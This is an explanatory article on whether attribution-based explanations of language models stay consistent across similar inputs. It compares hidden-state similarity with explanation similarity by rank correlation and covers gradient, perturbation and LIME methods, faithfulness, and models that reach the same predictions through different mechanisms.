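# Consistency of explanations across similar inputs: comparing hidden-state similarity with explanation similarity

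## What explanations, hidden states and consistency are

An explanation method works out which parts of an input led to a model's prediction. For text, it usually gives each word a score, which software can display as coloured highlights. One test of these methods is consistency, which means that two inputs should get similar explanations if the model processes them similarly, and different explanations if it doesn't.

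In *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021) gave the phrase "a sometimes tedious film" to a classifier that labels film reviews as positive or negative. It returned "negative" with a confidence of 0.98. When they replaced "tedious" with "exasperating", the label stayed the same and the confidence hardly moved (0.97), but the word scores that explain the label changed. The scores' centre of gravity along the sentence shifted by about four-fifths of a word position, which is a lot in a four-word phrase. The two explanations differ even though the classifier seems to have made the same decision both times.

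Perhaps the explanation method is unstable and the change in scores is noise. Or perhaps "exasperating" led to the same label by a different computation, in which case the explanation should have changed. Sinha and colleagues raised this question too. They had searched for swaps with this effect, so the example doesn't show how common it is. Their later swaps show that the label alone can't answer the question. With three words replaced, the classifier still returned "negative", but its confidence had dropped to 0.57, so something in the computation had clearly changed.

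### From text to prediction

A language model first splits a text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and looks up a vector (a list of numbers) for each one. This starting vector is the token's embedding. The text then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer computes a new vector for every token. These vectors are the hidden states, also known as activations. In a transformer, the architecture behind most current language models, a layer works by addition. *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) gives the update for one token as, in simplified notation,

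hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + aₗ + fₗ

where hₗ is the hidden state after layer l. The attention term aₗ brings in information from the vectors of other tokens, so that "sometimes" can affect what the model computes for "tedious". The feed-forward term fₗ depends only on the token's own vector, after attention has changed it. Since nothing is overwritten, a hidden state is always the embedding plus the sum of what the earlier layers added, as *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) points out.

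The last step turns a hidden state into a prediction. Much of the research on consistency uses BERT, a transformer that Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) built for tasks such as sentiment analysis. Its smaller version has 12 layers, and each hidden state holds 768 numbers. BERT puts a special marker in front of every text, and the marker's final hidden state represents the whole text. A classification layer multiplies this hidden state by a matrix with one row of weights per label, and the softmax function converts the results into probabilities. Models that generate text make predictions in much the same way, except that their labels are all the tokens in the vocabulary.

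A 20-token review therefore produces 12 × 20 × 768 = 184,320 hidden-state numbers in BERT, which then outputs one of two labels. Researchers in this field use "reasoning" to mean the computation that leads from input to prediction, without implying conscious thought. Hidden states are intermediate results of that computation, so they are a natural place to look for differences that the label doesn't show.

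### Three families of explanation methods

The explanations in most consistency tests are attributions, also called saliency scores, which give each token a number for how much it contributed to the prediction. Attribution methods differ mainly in how contribution is defined.

Gradient methods measure how sensitive a model's output is to its input. Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, started from a linear model, where the score for a class is w·x + b and the size of each weight in w shows how much the matching input matters. A deep network isn't linear, but a linear function approximates it close to any given input, and the weights of that function are the gradient of the score with respect to the input. Saliency uses this gradient directly. Input times gradient multiplies it by the input, so an input value near zero gets a low importance score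 even if the gradient is steep. Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, describe this as converting sensitivity into an estimate of importance. Both methods take little compute, since one backward pass yields the gradients for all tokens.

Perturbation methods change the input and observe the output. Occlusion replaces one token at a time with a blank and records how much the prediction changes. *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure* (2016) applies the same idea to hidden units as well as words. Occlusion can miss words that are redundant. Suppose a classifier returns "negative" whenever a review contains "dull" or "tedious", and a review contains both. Removing either word alone doesn't change the prediction, so occlusion gives both a score of zero. Shapley values, which come from game theory,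 avoid this by averaging a word's effect over every combination of the other words. In this example, they would give the two words equal credit. Computing them exactly is slow because the number of combinations doubles with each added token and exceeds a million for 20 tokens. Shapley sampling therefore approximates them using a fixed number of random combinations.

LIME, the best-known method of local approximation, replaces the model with a simpler one near the input in question. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, generate many copies of a text with random words missing, run the model on each, and fit a linear model to the results by minimising

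Σ π(z) · (f(z) − g(z))²

Here f(z) is the real model's output for an altered copy z, g(z) is the linear model's output, and π(z) is a weight that shrinks as the copy gets further from the original. The weights of the fitted linear model are the explanation. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that no linear model will fit well if the real model is strongly non-linear even in this small neighbourhood. Consistency is also harder to judge because both LIME and Shapley sampling draw random samples, so two explanations can differ a little through sampling alone.

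These methods can disagree badly, even when the model and the text are the same. *Will You Find These Shortcuts?* (Bastings, Ebert and colleagues, 2021) shows a film review in which one gradient method gives the token "eastwood" the highest score in the sentence, while LIME and input times gradient both give it the lowest.

### From a vector to one score per token

In gradient methods, the gradient for a token has one component for each dimension of the embedding (768 in BERT). Researchers must reduce these components to one score, an easily overlooked step that changes results a great deal. The two common choices are the mean of the components and their L2 norm, the square root of the sum of their squares.

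Suppose gradients have four dimensions instead of 768, and one token has the gradient (3, −3, 1, −1) and another has (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5). The mean is 0 for the first token and 0.5 for the second, while the L2 norms are about 4.5 and 1, respectively. The two rules rank the tokens in opposite order because the first token's positive and negative components cancel in the mean.

Whether they cancel depends on the implementation. In the formulas of *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods* (2022), saliency takes absolute values before averaging, while input times gradient keeps the signs. That difference would explain a pattern in *A Diagnostic Study of Explainability Techniques for Text Classification* (Atanasova, Simonsen and colleagues, 2020), which scored explanation methods on five properties, including consistency. For BERT on a task about whether one sentence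 follows from another, saliency averaged 0.77 over the five properties with the mean and 0.78 with the L2 norm, while input times gradient averaged 0.36 with the mean and 0.80 with the L2 norm. Atanasova and colleagues themselves suspect that averaging so many values smooths out the differences between tokens.

Bastings and colleagues could check explanations more directly because they knew which tokens mattered. They trained classifiers on ordinary reviews and comments with made-up tokens inserted that determined the label. The classifiers learned this rule almost perfectly, so a good explanation method should rank the inserted tokens first. On BERT, saliency with the L2 norm did so with a precision between 0.87 and 1.0, depending on the dataset and the kind of rule. With a signed mean, precision was between 0.34 and 0.46.

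The L2 norm is not always better. On an LSTM, an older kind of network that processes text one token after another, its precision fell to about 0.5 whenever the trick involved two tokens. Input times gradient, which did poorly on BERT, found single planted tokens in the LSTM without error. The L2 norm is also never negative, as *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (2024) observes, so it can't separate words that count towards a label from words that count against it. A consistency result for "saliency" or "input times gradient" means little without knowing which rule produced the scores.

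### Faithfulness and plausibility

The planted tokens test whether an explanation is faithful. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, define faithfulness as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process, and plausibility as how convincing it is to people. An explanation can have either without the other. Ribeiro and colleagues examined a classifier that sorted newsgroup posts into Christianity and atheism with 94% accuracy, and LIME attributed one of its predictions to words such as "Posting" and "Host". The explanation is implausible because these words have nothing to do with atheism, but it was apparently faithful to the classifier, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples, 99% of them in the atheism class.

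The opposite case, a reasonable-sounding explanation that has nothing to do with how the model reached its prediction, is more worrying. Jacovi and Goldberg give the example of a judge who sees such an explanation alongside a prediction that a defendant will reoffend. The judge may well trust the prediction more because of it. They conclude that tests of faithfulness should not use human ratings, because people who could tell whether an explanation matched the model's reasoning would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation.

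Outside artificial set-ups like the planted tokens, there is no observable ground truth for a model's reasoning against which to compare explanations. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, notes that tests of faithfulness rely on proxies, which may capture different aspects of it. Consistency is one such proxy. To use it, researchers only need to know which predictions came about in similar ways, not the correct explanation of any single prediction.

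### What makes two inputs similar

That last condition depends on what "similar" means, and the word has at least three senses here.

Two texts can be similar in wording or in meaning. "A sometimes tedious film" and "a never tedious film" differ by one word, but a reader would take them as opposite verdicts. "This movie drags in places" is similar in meaning to the first phrase, though they share no words. Sinha and colleagues wanted to preserve meaning, so they swapped words only for near-synonyms and checked that the whole sentence stayed close to the original.

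Similarity in processing depends on the model, and neither of the other kinds of similarity guarantees it. Bastings and colleagues cite findings that BERT classifiers trained on film reviews learn to ignore most of the text when it contains a rating such as "3 out of 10". For such a model, a complaint about the acting and a complaint about the film's length may be nearly the same input if both end with the same rating. An explanation method that highlighted the rating in both reviews and little else would describe the model correctly, even if the reviews look very different to a person.

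Only similarity in how a model processes two inputs bears directly on faithfulness. Atanasova and colleagues judged this similarity by comparing the model's activations on pairs of texts. They used word overlap only to choose the pairs, so that their sample would contain both close and distant ones.

They require that similar reasoning paths have similar scores, "and vice versa". The second half matters as much as the first. A method that always highlighted only the first word of the text would give similar explanations for similar reasoning, because it would give the same explanation for everything, but it would fail the requirement that different reasoning should bring different explanations.

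This second direction is harder to justify. An attribution for a 20-token review uses 20 numbers to summarise a computation with many thousands of intermediate values. Two computations could differ substantially and still depend on the same words to the same degree, in which case identical attributions would be correct. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly argue that explanations in general are approximations that lose information, so some mismatch with the reasoning is inevitable and faithfulness is better treated as a matter of degree. A consistency test can allow for this by checking only whether explanations tend to differ more when hidden states differ more, which a rank correlation such as Spearman's ρ measures over many pairs.

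Jacovi and Goldberg use the term "prediction assumption" for the idea that similar decisions on similar inputs go with similar reasoning. Someone who accepts it would blame the explanation method for the changed highlights in the tedious film example. Comparing the hidden states for "tedious" and "exasperating" provides a further check. If they are close together, the method is suspect, but if they are far apart, the changed highlights may accurately reflect a change in the model.

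## Why the same prediction does not show the same reasoning

Robnik-Šikonja and Bohanec, in *Perturbation-based explanations of prediction models* (2018), call an explanation method consistent if it gives similar explanations for different models that make the same prediction, and stable if it gives similar explanations for similar inputs to a single model. Older definitions of consistency, including theirs, don't mention hidden states.

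*Properties of Explanations*, a chapter of Christoph Molnar's online textbook on machine learning, adopts both definitions. Molnar considers stability desirable unless a small change in the input strongly changes the prediction. He finds consistency "somewhat tricky" because two models can make similar predictions from different features, in which case their explanations should differ. Researchers call this the Rashomon effect, after Kurosawa's film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Atanasova and colleagues object to both definitions on similar grounds, so they compare activations instead.

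Jacovi and Goldberg found the same reliance on predictions in much of the research on faithfulness. What they call the model assumption holds that two models make the same predictions if and only if they reason in the same way. The prediction assumption is the counterpart for one model and similar inputs. Each leads to a test:

- A method is unfaithful if it explains two models differently although they make the same decisions.
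- A method is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs.

The model assumption also implies that an explanation that can make predictions itself, such as a decision tree, is unfaithful if its predictions differ from the model's.

Jacovi and Goldberg report that the field relies on these assumptions, but leave it to later work to determine whether they are true. They consider the prediction assumption more useful for disproof than for proof, because a single counterexample is enough to fail a method, while showing that it passes could require checking every possible input. Because they treat faithfulness as a matter of degree, they ask for graded criteria, which could measure how faithful a method is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs.

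But a disproof of this kind depends on the assumption that two models make the same prediction if and only if they use the same reasoning. One half of this assumption, that the same reasoning leads to the same prediction, is safe for two models given the same input, because running the same computation gives the same output. The tests need the other half, that the same prediction implies the same reasoning. Without it, two different explanations may mean that the explanation method is wrong or that the models reason differently.

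When one model processes two inputs, different labels may not indicate different reasoning either. A classifier can do almost the same computation on two reviews but label them differently because it gives one a 51% chance of being negative and the other 49%.

### Where the assumptions fail

A model that returns the larger of two numbers, max(x₁, x₂), gives 1 for both the input (1, 0) and the input (0, 1). At (1, 0), a small increase in x₁ raises the output by the same amount and a small increase in x₂ does not change it, so the gradient is (1, 0). At (0, 1), the gradient is (0, 1). Occlusion gives the same attributions if the blank value is 0. At (1, 0), blanking x₁ lowers the output from 1 to 0, and blanking x₂ changes nothing. A method that gave both inputs the same explanation would be wrong about at least one of them.

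The computation differs too. A neural network can calculate the maximum as

max(x₁, x₂) = x₂ + ReLU(x₁ − x₂)

where ReLU returns its argument if it is positive and 0 otherwise. At (1, 0), the whole output comes from the ReLU unit. At (0, 1), that unit is at zero and the whole output comes from x₂.

The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) are arguably too different for the prediction assumption to cover them, but the gradient also flips from (1, 0) to (0, 1) between the nearly identical inputs (1, 0.99) and (0.99, 1), where the output is 1 both times. (The ReLU unit moves only from 0.01 to 0, so a test that compares hidden states would have trouble here as well.) Shapley values, again with 0 as the blank, hardly change, going from (0.505, 0.495) to (0.495, 0.505). A stability test would therefore fail the gradient and pass Shapley values, although both describe the model correctly under their different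 definitions of contribution.

The models f(x₁, x₂) = x₁ and g(x₁, x₂) = x₂ make the same predictions on any dataset where x₁ and x₂ are equal in every example. Their gradients are still (1, 0) and (0, 1), which is correct, since each model uses only one feature. The first of Jacovi and Goldberg's tests would count the gradient as unfaithful because it differs between models that make the same predictions. The two models make different predictions only when x₁ and x₂ differ, as in the input (1, 0), where f returns 1 and g returns 0.

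Real data contain many features that can stand in for each other. *Agree to Disagree* (Watson, Awwad Shiekh Hasan and Al Moubayed, 2021) describes earlier pneumonia classifiers that relied on parts of the X-ray that indicated which hospital had taken it, such as a metal token placed by radiologists. This worked reasonably well because some hospitals had more pneumonia than others. A classifier that relied on the lungs could give many of the same patients the same label. *Same Accuracy, Different Gene Panels* (2025) cites findings that different families of classifiers reach similar accuracy on cancer data but rank substantially different genes at the top.

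The models f and g differ on (1, 0), so a defender of the model assumption can still say that they don't make the same predictions. But two models can have different hidden states even when they agree on every possible input. A linear network with two layers computes y = W₂W₁x, and its hidden state is W₁x. For any invertible matrix G, replacing W₁ with GW₁ and W₂ with W₂G⁻¹ changes the hidden state to GW₁x but leaves the output unchanged, because G and its inverse cancel. *Not all solutions are created equal* (Braun, Grant and Saxe, 2026) proves that deep linear networks can compute similar functions with dissimilar representations, and dissimilar functions with similar representations. It's debatable whether a change like this amounts to different reasoning, since the new hidden state holds the same information in another form.

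In *The price of knowing how a network computes*, He, Wu and colleagues (2026) constructed two networks. One is a recurrent network of four units, in which the input reaches the output through all the other units. The other is a chain, in which the input travels along a single path. If an experimenter sets the input and reads the output two steps later, the output probabilities are exactly the same in both networks, so no number of such trials can tell them apart. The two networks match only at that delay, but He and colleagues prove that, for any chosen delay, every recurrent network has a feed-forward network that matches it in the same way.

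Different mechanisms can realise the same function, which philosophers call multiple realisability. *On the use of foundation models in cognitive science* (2026) warns that two systems can therefore be less similar inside than their matching behaviour suggests.

Gradients, occlusion and Shapley values depend only on the function from input to output, so two models that give the same output for every input must get identical attributions from these methods, however differently they compute it. Bogaert, de Marneffe and colleagues (2023) call this requirement implementation invariance in *Explanation sensitivity to the randomness of large language models*, using a term from Sundararajan and colleagues (2017). They also note the objection that two different algorithms may reach the same solution, in which case identical explanations would hide the difference between them.

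So if such a method gives two models different attributions for the same input, then, sampling noise aside, their functions differ somewhere around that input, even if both models return the same label for the input itself, as f and g do. For methods that use a model's internal values, such as attention weights, different attributions don't guarantee that the functions differ.

### Models that agree in output and differ in explanation

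The best-known dispute about these assumptions was over attention weights. In the classifiers studied, an LSTM computed a hidden state for each token, and an attention layer took a weighted average of these states. Many researchers treated the weights as an explanation of the prediction. In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) changed the weights for one text at a time and found very different weights that left the prediction almost unchanged. They concluded that the weights couldn't faithfully explain the prediction.

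Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that no trained model had produced the alternative attention weights that gave the same prediction. Film reviews in one of the datasets average 179 tokens, so about 179 weights feed into a single output number, and unsurprisingly many combinations give the same result. They also argued that attention offers one possible explanation, so finding another doesn't make the first false.

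Their own test was to train complete models, which they called adversaries, to make the same predictions as an original model with different attention. For each text, training minimised

TVD(ŷₐ, ŷ_b) − λ · KL(αₐ ‖ α_b)

where ŷₐ and ŷ_b are the predictions of the adversary and the original, and αₐ and α_b are their attention weights. TVD, the total variation distance, is half the sum of the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities. KL is a measure of how far apart two distributions are, and λ sets how strongly training rewards different attention.

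The table gives results for two diagnosis tasks that use hospital notes (diabetes and anaemia) and two sets of film reviews (SST and IMDb). F1 measures accuracy by combining precision and recall. The last column gives the Jensen-Shannon divergence between the attention weights, on a scale from 0 to about 0.69.

| Dataset | F1 of original | F1 of adversary | Difference in predictions (TVD) | Difference in attention |
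|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
| Anaemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| SST | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| IMDb | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

Wiegreffe and Pinter trained adversarial models that predict as well as the originals and make nearly the same predictions, but with very different attention weights. Jacovi and Goldberg cite this experiment as an example of how to disprove faithfulness under the model assumption. But the adversaries are separate models that were trained to differ from the originals, so their attention weights might correctly describe a different computation.

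A further experiment by Wiegreffe and Pinter gives some support to this reading. They fed the weights to a simpler network that processes each token on its own. On IMDb, this network reached an F1 of 0.905 with the original model's weights, 0.863 with equal weights for all tokens, and only 0.700 with the weights of an adversary that they had pushed further from the original. SST showed the same pattern, but on anaemia the adversary's weights did just as well as the original's. The adversary's weights therefore usually carry little information about which words matter on their own, although the adversary itself predicts well. A likely reason is that an LSTM's hidden state at one token also contains information about the tokens around it, so a high weight on "the" can pass on information about "brilliant".

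Nobody needs to train an adversary to get different explanations. Training the same architecture again with a different random seed, the number that sets the initial weights and the order of the examples, is often enough. Watson and colleagues did this for networks that recognise handwritten digits and for networks that detect fluid in the lungs on chest X-rays. They explained the predictions with SHAP, which approximates Shapley values, and with integrated gradients, which add up the gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one. They then trained a simple classifier to tell from an explanation which of two networks it belonged to. If M is this classifier's accuracy, the consistency of the explanations is

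C = 1 − 2·|M − 0.5|

averaged over pairs of networks. It is 1 if the classifier can only guess (M = 0.5) and 0 if it is always right.

For the X-ray networks, consistency was about 0.33 with SHAP and 0.17 with integrated gradients. For ResNet18, a deep network trained on the digits, it was 0 with SHAP. Support vector machines, an older type of classifier whose training leads to a single best solution, scored 0.94 on the digits, also with SHAP, so SHAP's sampling noise can't account for much of the difference.

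The measure is strict, because a classifier can separate two sets of explanations perfectly even when they differ only slightly, as long as they always differ in the same way. Watson and colleagues also matched the networks by overall accuracy and didn't check that they agreed on each image. This hardly matters for the digits, since two networks that are each 99.4% accurate can disagree on at most about 1.2% of the images. But the X-ray networks were only about 76% accurate, so two of them could disagree on nearly half of the images. Some of the difference in their explanations may therefore reflect different predictions.

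Bogaert and colleagues compared explanations only for texts on which the models agreed. They trained CamemBERT, a French relative of BERT, 200 times to distinguish news articles from opinion pieces, changing only the random seed. The 100 models closest in accuracy all scored between 95.0% and 95.7%, a difference that was not statistically significant. For two such texts, both short news texts, they correlated the token scores from different models. A correlation of 1 would mean identical explanations, and 0 would mean unrelated ones. They found 0.13 for one text and 0.38 for the other. Choosing the 100 most accurate models instead gave 0.15 and 0.42.

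In one example, three models with different seeds all correctly classified a text as news. The explanations for two of them highlighted mainly punctuation, conjunctions and quotation marks, while the explanation for the third highlighted political actors such as "gouvernement" and "l'Union européenne".

The correlations are not enough to show that the third model had learned to recognise news by its subject and the other two by its style. They come from only two texts and one explanation method, layer-wise relevance propagation, which passes a prediction back through the layers and divides it among the tokens. Because this method uses a model's internal values, two models could get different scores even if they compute the same function. Bogaert and colleagues themselves suggest that scores for single tokens may be too simple to represent what the models compute, which could make the explanations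 more sensitive to randomness. *The Impact of Stochasticity on the Rashomon Effect in Machine Learning* (2026), which uses the term "decision-basis multiplicity" for models that reach the same decision from different evidence, also warns against treating low agreement between attributions as conclusive evidence of different mechanisms.

### Different mechanisms behind the same answers

Better evidence comes from studies that don't use explanation methods. McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019), in *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, trained 100 copies of BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another. The copies started from the same pretrained weights and differed only in the initial weights of the classification layer and the order of the training examples. On the standard test data, MNLI, the copies scored between 83.6% and 84.8%, and any two gave the same label to 93.1% of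 the examples on average.

McCoy and colleagues then tested the 100 copies on HANS, a dataset designed to expose shortcuts. One shortcut is to answer that the first sentence implies the second whenever the second reuses the first's words. This works on most ordinary examples but fails when the subject and object are swapped. For example, "the doctor visited the lawyer" doesn't imply "the lawyer visited the doctor". On such sentences, the copies' accuracy ranged from 0% to 66.2%. Guessing would give 50%, so even the best copy was far from reliable. Still, a copy that is always wrong and one that is right about two-thirds of the time can't be using word order in the same way.

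*Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity* (2023) describes the more successful copies as using syntactic features and the rest as using something close to an unordered "bag of words". When both kinds of model answer "yes" on an ordinary example, a faithful method might well have to explain them differently. Under the model assumption, that difference would count against the method.

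Each attention layer of a transformer consists of several heads that work in parallel. He and colleagues tested which heads in language models carry the answer in sentences such as "Anna and Tom arrived, and Tom gave the keys to", where the model should continue with "Anna". They ran the model on a second prompt with the names arranged so that "Tom" was the right answer, and copied the outputs of a few heads at the last token into the first run. If the model now preferred "Tom", those heads carried the answer. They counted a set of heads as sufficient if copying its outputs switched the model's preference on more than 90% of prompts.

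They applied this test to ten training runs of Pythia-160m, a small language model with 144 heads. The runs differed only in random seed, and all ten models were between 91% and 99% accurate on the task. One head was sufficient in two models, four models needed two heads, and three models needed three heads. In the remaining model, no pair was sufficient, and the smallest set that the search found had five heads.

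The 90% threshold exaggerates some of these differences, because a head that works on 89% of prompts fails and one that works on 91% passes. But the underlying rates also vary widely. The best single head carried the answer on 99.4% of prompts in one model and on 23.6% in another. The mechanism also changed within a single training run. From step 20,000 onwards, one model's accuracy stayed between 94% and 100%, while the share of prompts on which its best head carried the answer fell from a peak of 93% to 29%.

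Two smaller findings are consistent with this. In *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026), one training run on a bracket-matching task produced a model with specialised attention in the first layer, while the other models had it in the second, but accuracy was comparable. *surprisal is Not a Theory* (2026) finds that the top next-word predictions of Pythia, GPT-2 and RoBERTa form through very different changes from layer to layer, though this is less surprising because the three models differ in design and training.

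However, *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) compares language models trained from different seeds and finds their large-scale structure very similar, including how particular kinds of token pattern cluster together. Braun and colleagues also find that linear networks need task-specific representations to keep working when noise disturbs their weights, which greatly reduces the range of representations they can use. These results are compatible with those of He and colleagues, because two models could have the same overall organisation and still use different heads for a given task.

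### Several mechanisms in one model

A single model may contain several mechanisms for the same answer, so a prediction may not have one definite line of reasoning behind it. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025), language models typically use several mechanisms at once, and their combined effect produces the output. Claude 3.5, for instance, completes "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" using at least two pathways. Two prompts could therefore get the same answer from different mixtures of the same pathways, and the difference wouldn't be visible in the answer.

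In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) searched GPT-2 for small sub-networks that can do the two-name task when the rest of the model is switched off. They found one with 1,158 connections and another with 1,289. Both gave the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of all the connections in either. Chen and colleagues conclude that no single sub-network is *the* mechanism for the task.

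It is less clear whether the intact model uses both sub-networks. When Chen and colleagues removed the first sub-network and kept the rest of the model, accuracy fell to 46%, although about 93% of the second sub-network's connections were still in place. Either the few connections the two share matter a lot, or the second sub-network works properly only when the rest of the model is inactive.

Even in a tiny network, knowing every weight doesn't identify a single explanation of how the network computes its output. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained a network with two hidden layers of three units each to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network was small enough that they could list every candidate explanation. Many different parts of it computed XOR perfectly on their own, and many of these parts had more than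 one valid interpretation. Two different algorithms also passed the standard causal test, in which researchers change an intermediate value and check that the output changes as the algorithm predicts.

Whether two computations count as the same reasoning depends on the level of description, because they may implement the same algorithm with different units. This is another reason to prefer the graded criteria that Jacovi and Goldberg call for over a yes-or-no verdict, whether a test compares predictions or hidden states.

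### The case for comparing predictions

Prediction-based tests are practical because anyone who can run a model can use them. Many commercial models are available only through an interface that returns outputs, so outsiders can't compare their hidden states. Predictions also allow comparisons between very different kinds of model. For example, the labels from a support vector machine, which has no hidden layers, can be compared directly with those from a neural network.

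Agreement between two models is also stronger evidence that they compute the same function when they have been tested on more inputs. With n yes-or-no features, there are 2ⁿ possible inputs and 2^(2ⁿ) possible functions that return yes or no. If the second model agrees with the first on k different inputs, 2^(2ⁿ − k) functions remain possible for it. With three features, there are 256 possible functions before testing, 16 after the models agree on four inputs, and one after they agree on all eight.

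No one can test every possible text, so the choice of inputs matters more than their number. A thousand examples in which x₁ equals x₂ can't separate f from g, but the single input (1, 0) can. Similarly, the HANS examples separated copies of BERT that had looked almost interchangeable on the 9,815 MNLI test examples. Agreement on inputs chosen to separate the likely mechanisms is real evidence that two models work alike.

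The same idea can preserve part of the prediction assumption. The inputs (1, 0) and (0, 1) give the same output for max(x₁, x₂), so a test that compares only outputs cannot distinguish them. A test that also compares how the output responds to small changes in x₁ or x₂ can. A stricter stability test could therefore require similar explanations only for inputs at which the model responds similarly to a range of changes. However, occlusion measures essentially the same responses, so such a test would use one explanation method to grade the others and would favour those that define contribution in the same way.

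Even perfect agreement between predictions narrows down only the function being computed, not how it is computed. For the recurrent network and the chain that He and colleagues built, input-output trials at the chosen delay provide no evidence about which is which. If the experimenter also records one unit inside the network, about 17 trials are enough to tell them apart with odds of 20 to 1.

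## How rank correlation compares hidden-state and explanation distances

He and colleagues had designed both of their networks, so they knew which single unit to record to tell them apart. In a model like BERT, nobody knows in advance which of the many thousands of hidden-state numbers matter. Atanasova and colleagues therefore compute two distances for each pair of texts, one between their hidden states and one between their explanations. The explanation method's dataset consistency is the rank correlation between these two distances over many pairs.

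### The procedure

The test needs a trained model, an explanation method and a set of texts. It has four steps:

1. Choose pairs of texts.
2. Run the model on both texts in a pair and take the absolute difference between their hidden states, averaged over layers and units. This is the hidden-state distance.
3. Take the absolute difference between the attributions for the two texts. This is the explanation distance.
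4. Rank the pairs by hidden-state distance, rank them again by explanation distance, and compute Spearman's ρ between the two rankings.

In symbols, the hidden-state distance between texts i and j is

D(i, j) = (1/m) · Σ |hₖ(i) − hₖ(j)|

where hₖ(i) is the k-th of the m hidden-state numbers for text i. The absolute value has to come before the average, or positive and negative differences would cancel. The hidden states (1, −1) and (−1, 1) have the same mean, for example, but their mean absolute difference is 2.

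A set of N texts contains N(N − 1)/2 pairs. e-SNLI, one of the three datasets that Atanasova and colleagues used, has 9,824 test examples, which form about 48 million pairs. To save computing time, they took only 4,000 pairs from each dataset: the 2,000 with the most words in common, and 2,000 sampled from the rest.

This mix of close and distant pairs can inflate ρ. Suppose the high-overlap half of the pairs all had smaller hidden-state and explanation distances than the other half, but the two distances were unrelated within each half. ρ would still be about 0.75, although the method would only have separated near-duplicates from unrelated texts. Computing ρ separately for each half would reveal this, because both values would be near zero.

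Subtracting hidden states works only if both texts have the same number of them, and longer texts have more. For the LSTM, Atanasova and colleagues therefore compared only the output activation that the model uses for its prediction.

Attributions also depend on the label they explain, since "tedious" counts towards "negative" and against "positive". In the formula for dataset consistency, both explanations in a pair refer to the same label, the correct one for the first text. Otherwise, a positive and a negative review could get similar scores just because each explanation highlights the words that support its own label. However, swapping the two texts may change the distance.

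Atanasova and colleagues also rescale the differences to a common range, because some methods produce very small scores. Rescaling the final distances doesn't change their order, so it can't affect ρ.

A companion measure, rationale consistency, uses the same calculation to compare two models on the same text. The models share an architecture but differ in random seed, and some are untrained, so that the comparison includes models with very different reasoning. ρ is high if the explanations from two models differ most on the texts where their hidden states differ most.

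### Why the test uses ranks

For n pairs without ties, Spearman's ρ is

ρ = 1 − 6·Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

where d is the difference between a pair's two ranks. This equals Pearson's correlation computed on the ranks instead of the distances themselves. Pearson's correlation measures how close the points lie to a straight line, while Spearman's measures only whether one quantity tends to rise with the other.

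Atanasova and colleagues point out that hidden-state distance and explanation distance don't have to be proportional. For instance, explanation distance may well level off, because two explanations that already highlight completely different words can't become much more different, while the hidden states can keep moving apart.

If ρ is 1, both distances rank the pairs in the same order, from closest to most distant. If ρ is near 0, knowing the distance between two hidden states doesn't help predict the distance between their explanations. Random attributions should score about 0. A clearly negative ρ would mean that the method tends to give less similar explanations for texts that the model processes more similarly, which is worse than random.

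The rank correlation ρ can be high even when the differences between explanations are too small to see. If a method's attributions differed only in the sixth decimal place, but the distances between them ranked in the same order as the hidden-state distances, ρ would be 1 and every heat map would look the same.

### An example with four texts

Four texts, A to D, form six pairs. Suppose that their distances are as follows.

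| Pair | Hidden-state distance | Rank | Explanation distance | Rank | d² |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AB | 0.10 | 1 | 0.05 | 1 | 0 |
| AC | 0.40 | 3 | 0.20 | 2 | 1 |
| AD | 0.70 | 5 | 0.45 | 4 | 1 |
| BC | 0.35 | 2 | 0.30 | 3 | 1 |
| BD | 0.80 | 6 | 0.90 | 6 | 0 |
| CD | 0.50 | 4 | 0.60 | 5 | 1 |

The squared rank differences add up to 4, so

ρ = 1 − (6 · 4) / (6 · 35) = 1 − 24/210 = 0.886

The two rankings agree on the closest pair and the most distant one. They disagree about AC and BC, and about AD and CD.

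Pearson's correlation for the same numbers is 0.88, almost the same as ρ. But if the explanation distance for BD were 9.0 instead of 0.90, Pearson's correlation would fall to 0.66, while ρ would stay at 0.886 because BD would still have the largest explanation distance. This makes ρ useful with gradient methods, whose scores can be much larger for some texts than for others.

### Pairs that share a text

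If the two rankings were unrelated, all 720 possible orderings of the six pairs would be equally likely. Twelve of them give a ρ of at least 0.886, so the usual one-sided p-value is 12/720, or 0.017.

This p-value is too small because the six pairs are not independent. They come from only four texts, and each text appears in three pairs. If the model processes D unusually and D also happens to get an unusual explanation, the distances for AD, BD and CD all rise in both columns, so one coincidence is counted as three pieces of evidence.

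The Mantel test, which Nathan Mantel published in 1967, solves this by shuffling texts instead of pairs. In the example, it keeps the hidden-state distances fixed, reassigns the four explanations to the four texts in all 24 possible ways, and computes ρ each time. If the explanations were unrelated to the hidden states, the true assignment would be no more likely than any other to give a high ρ.

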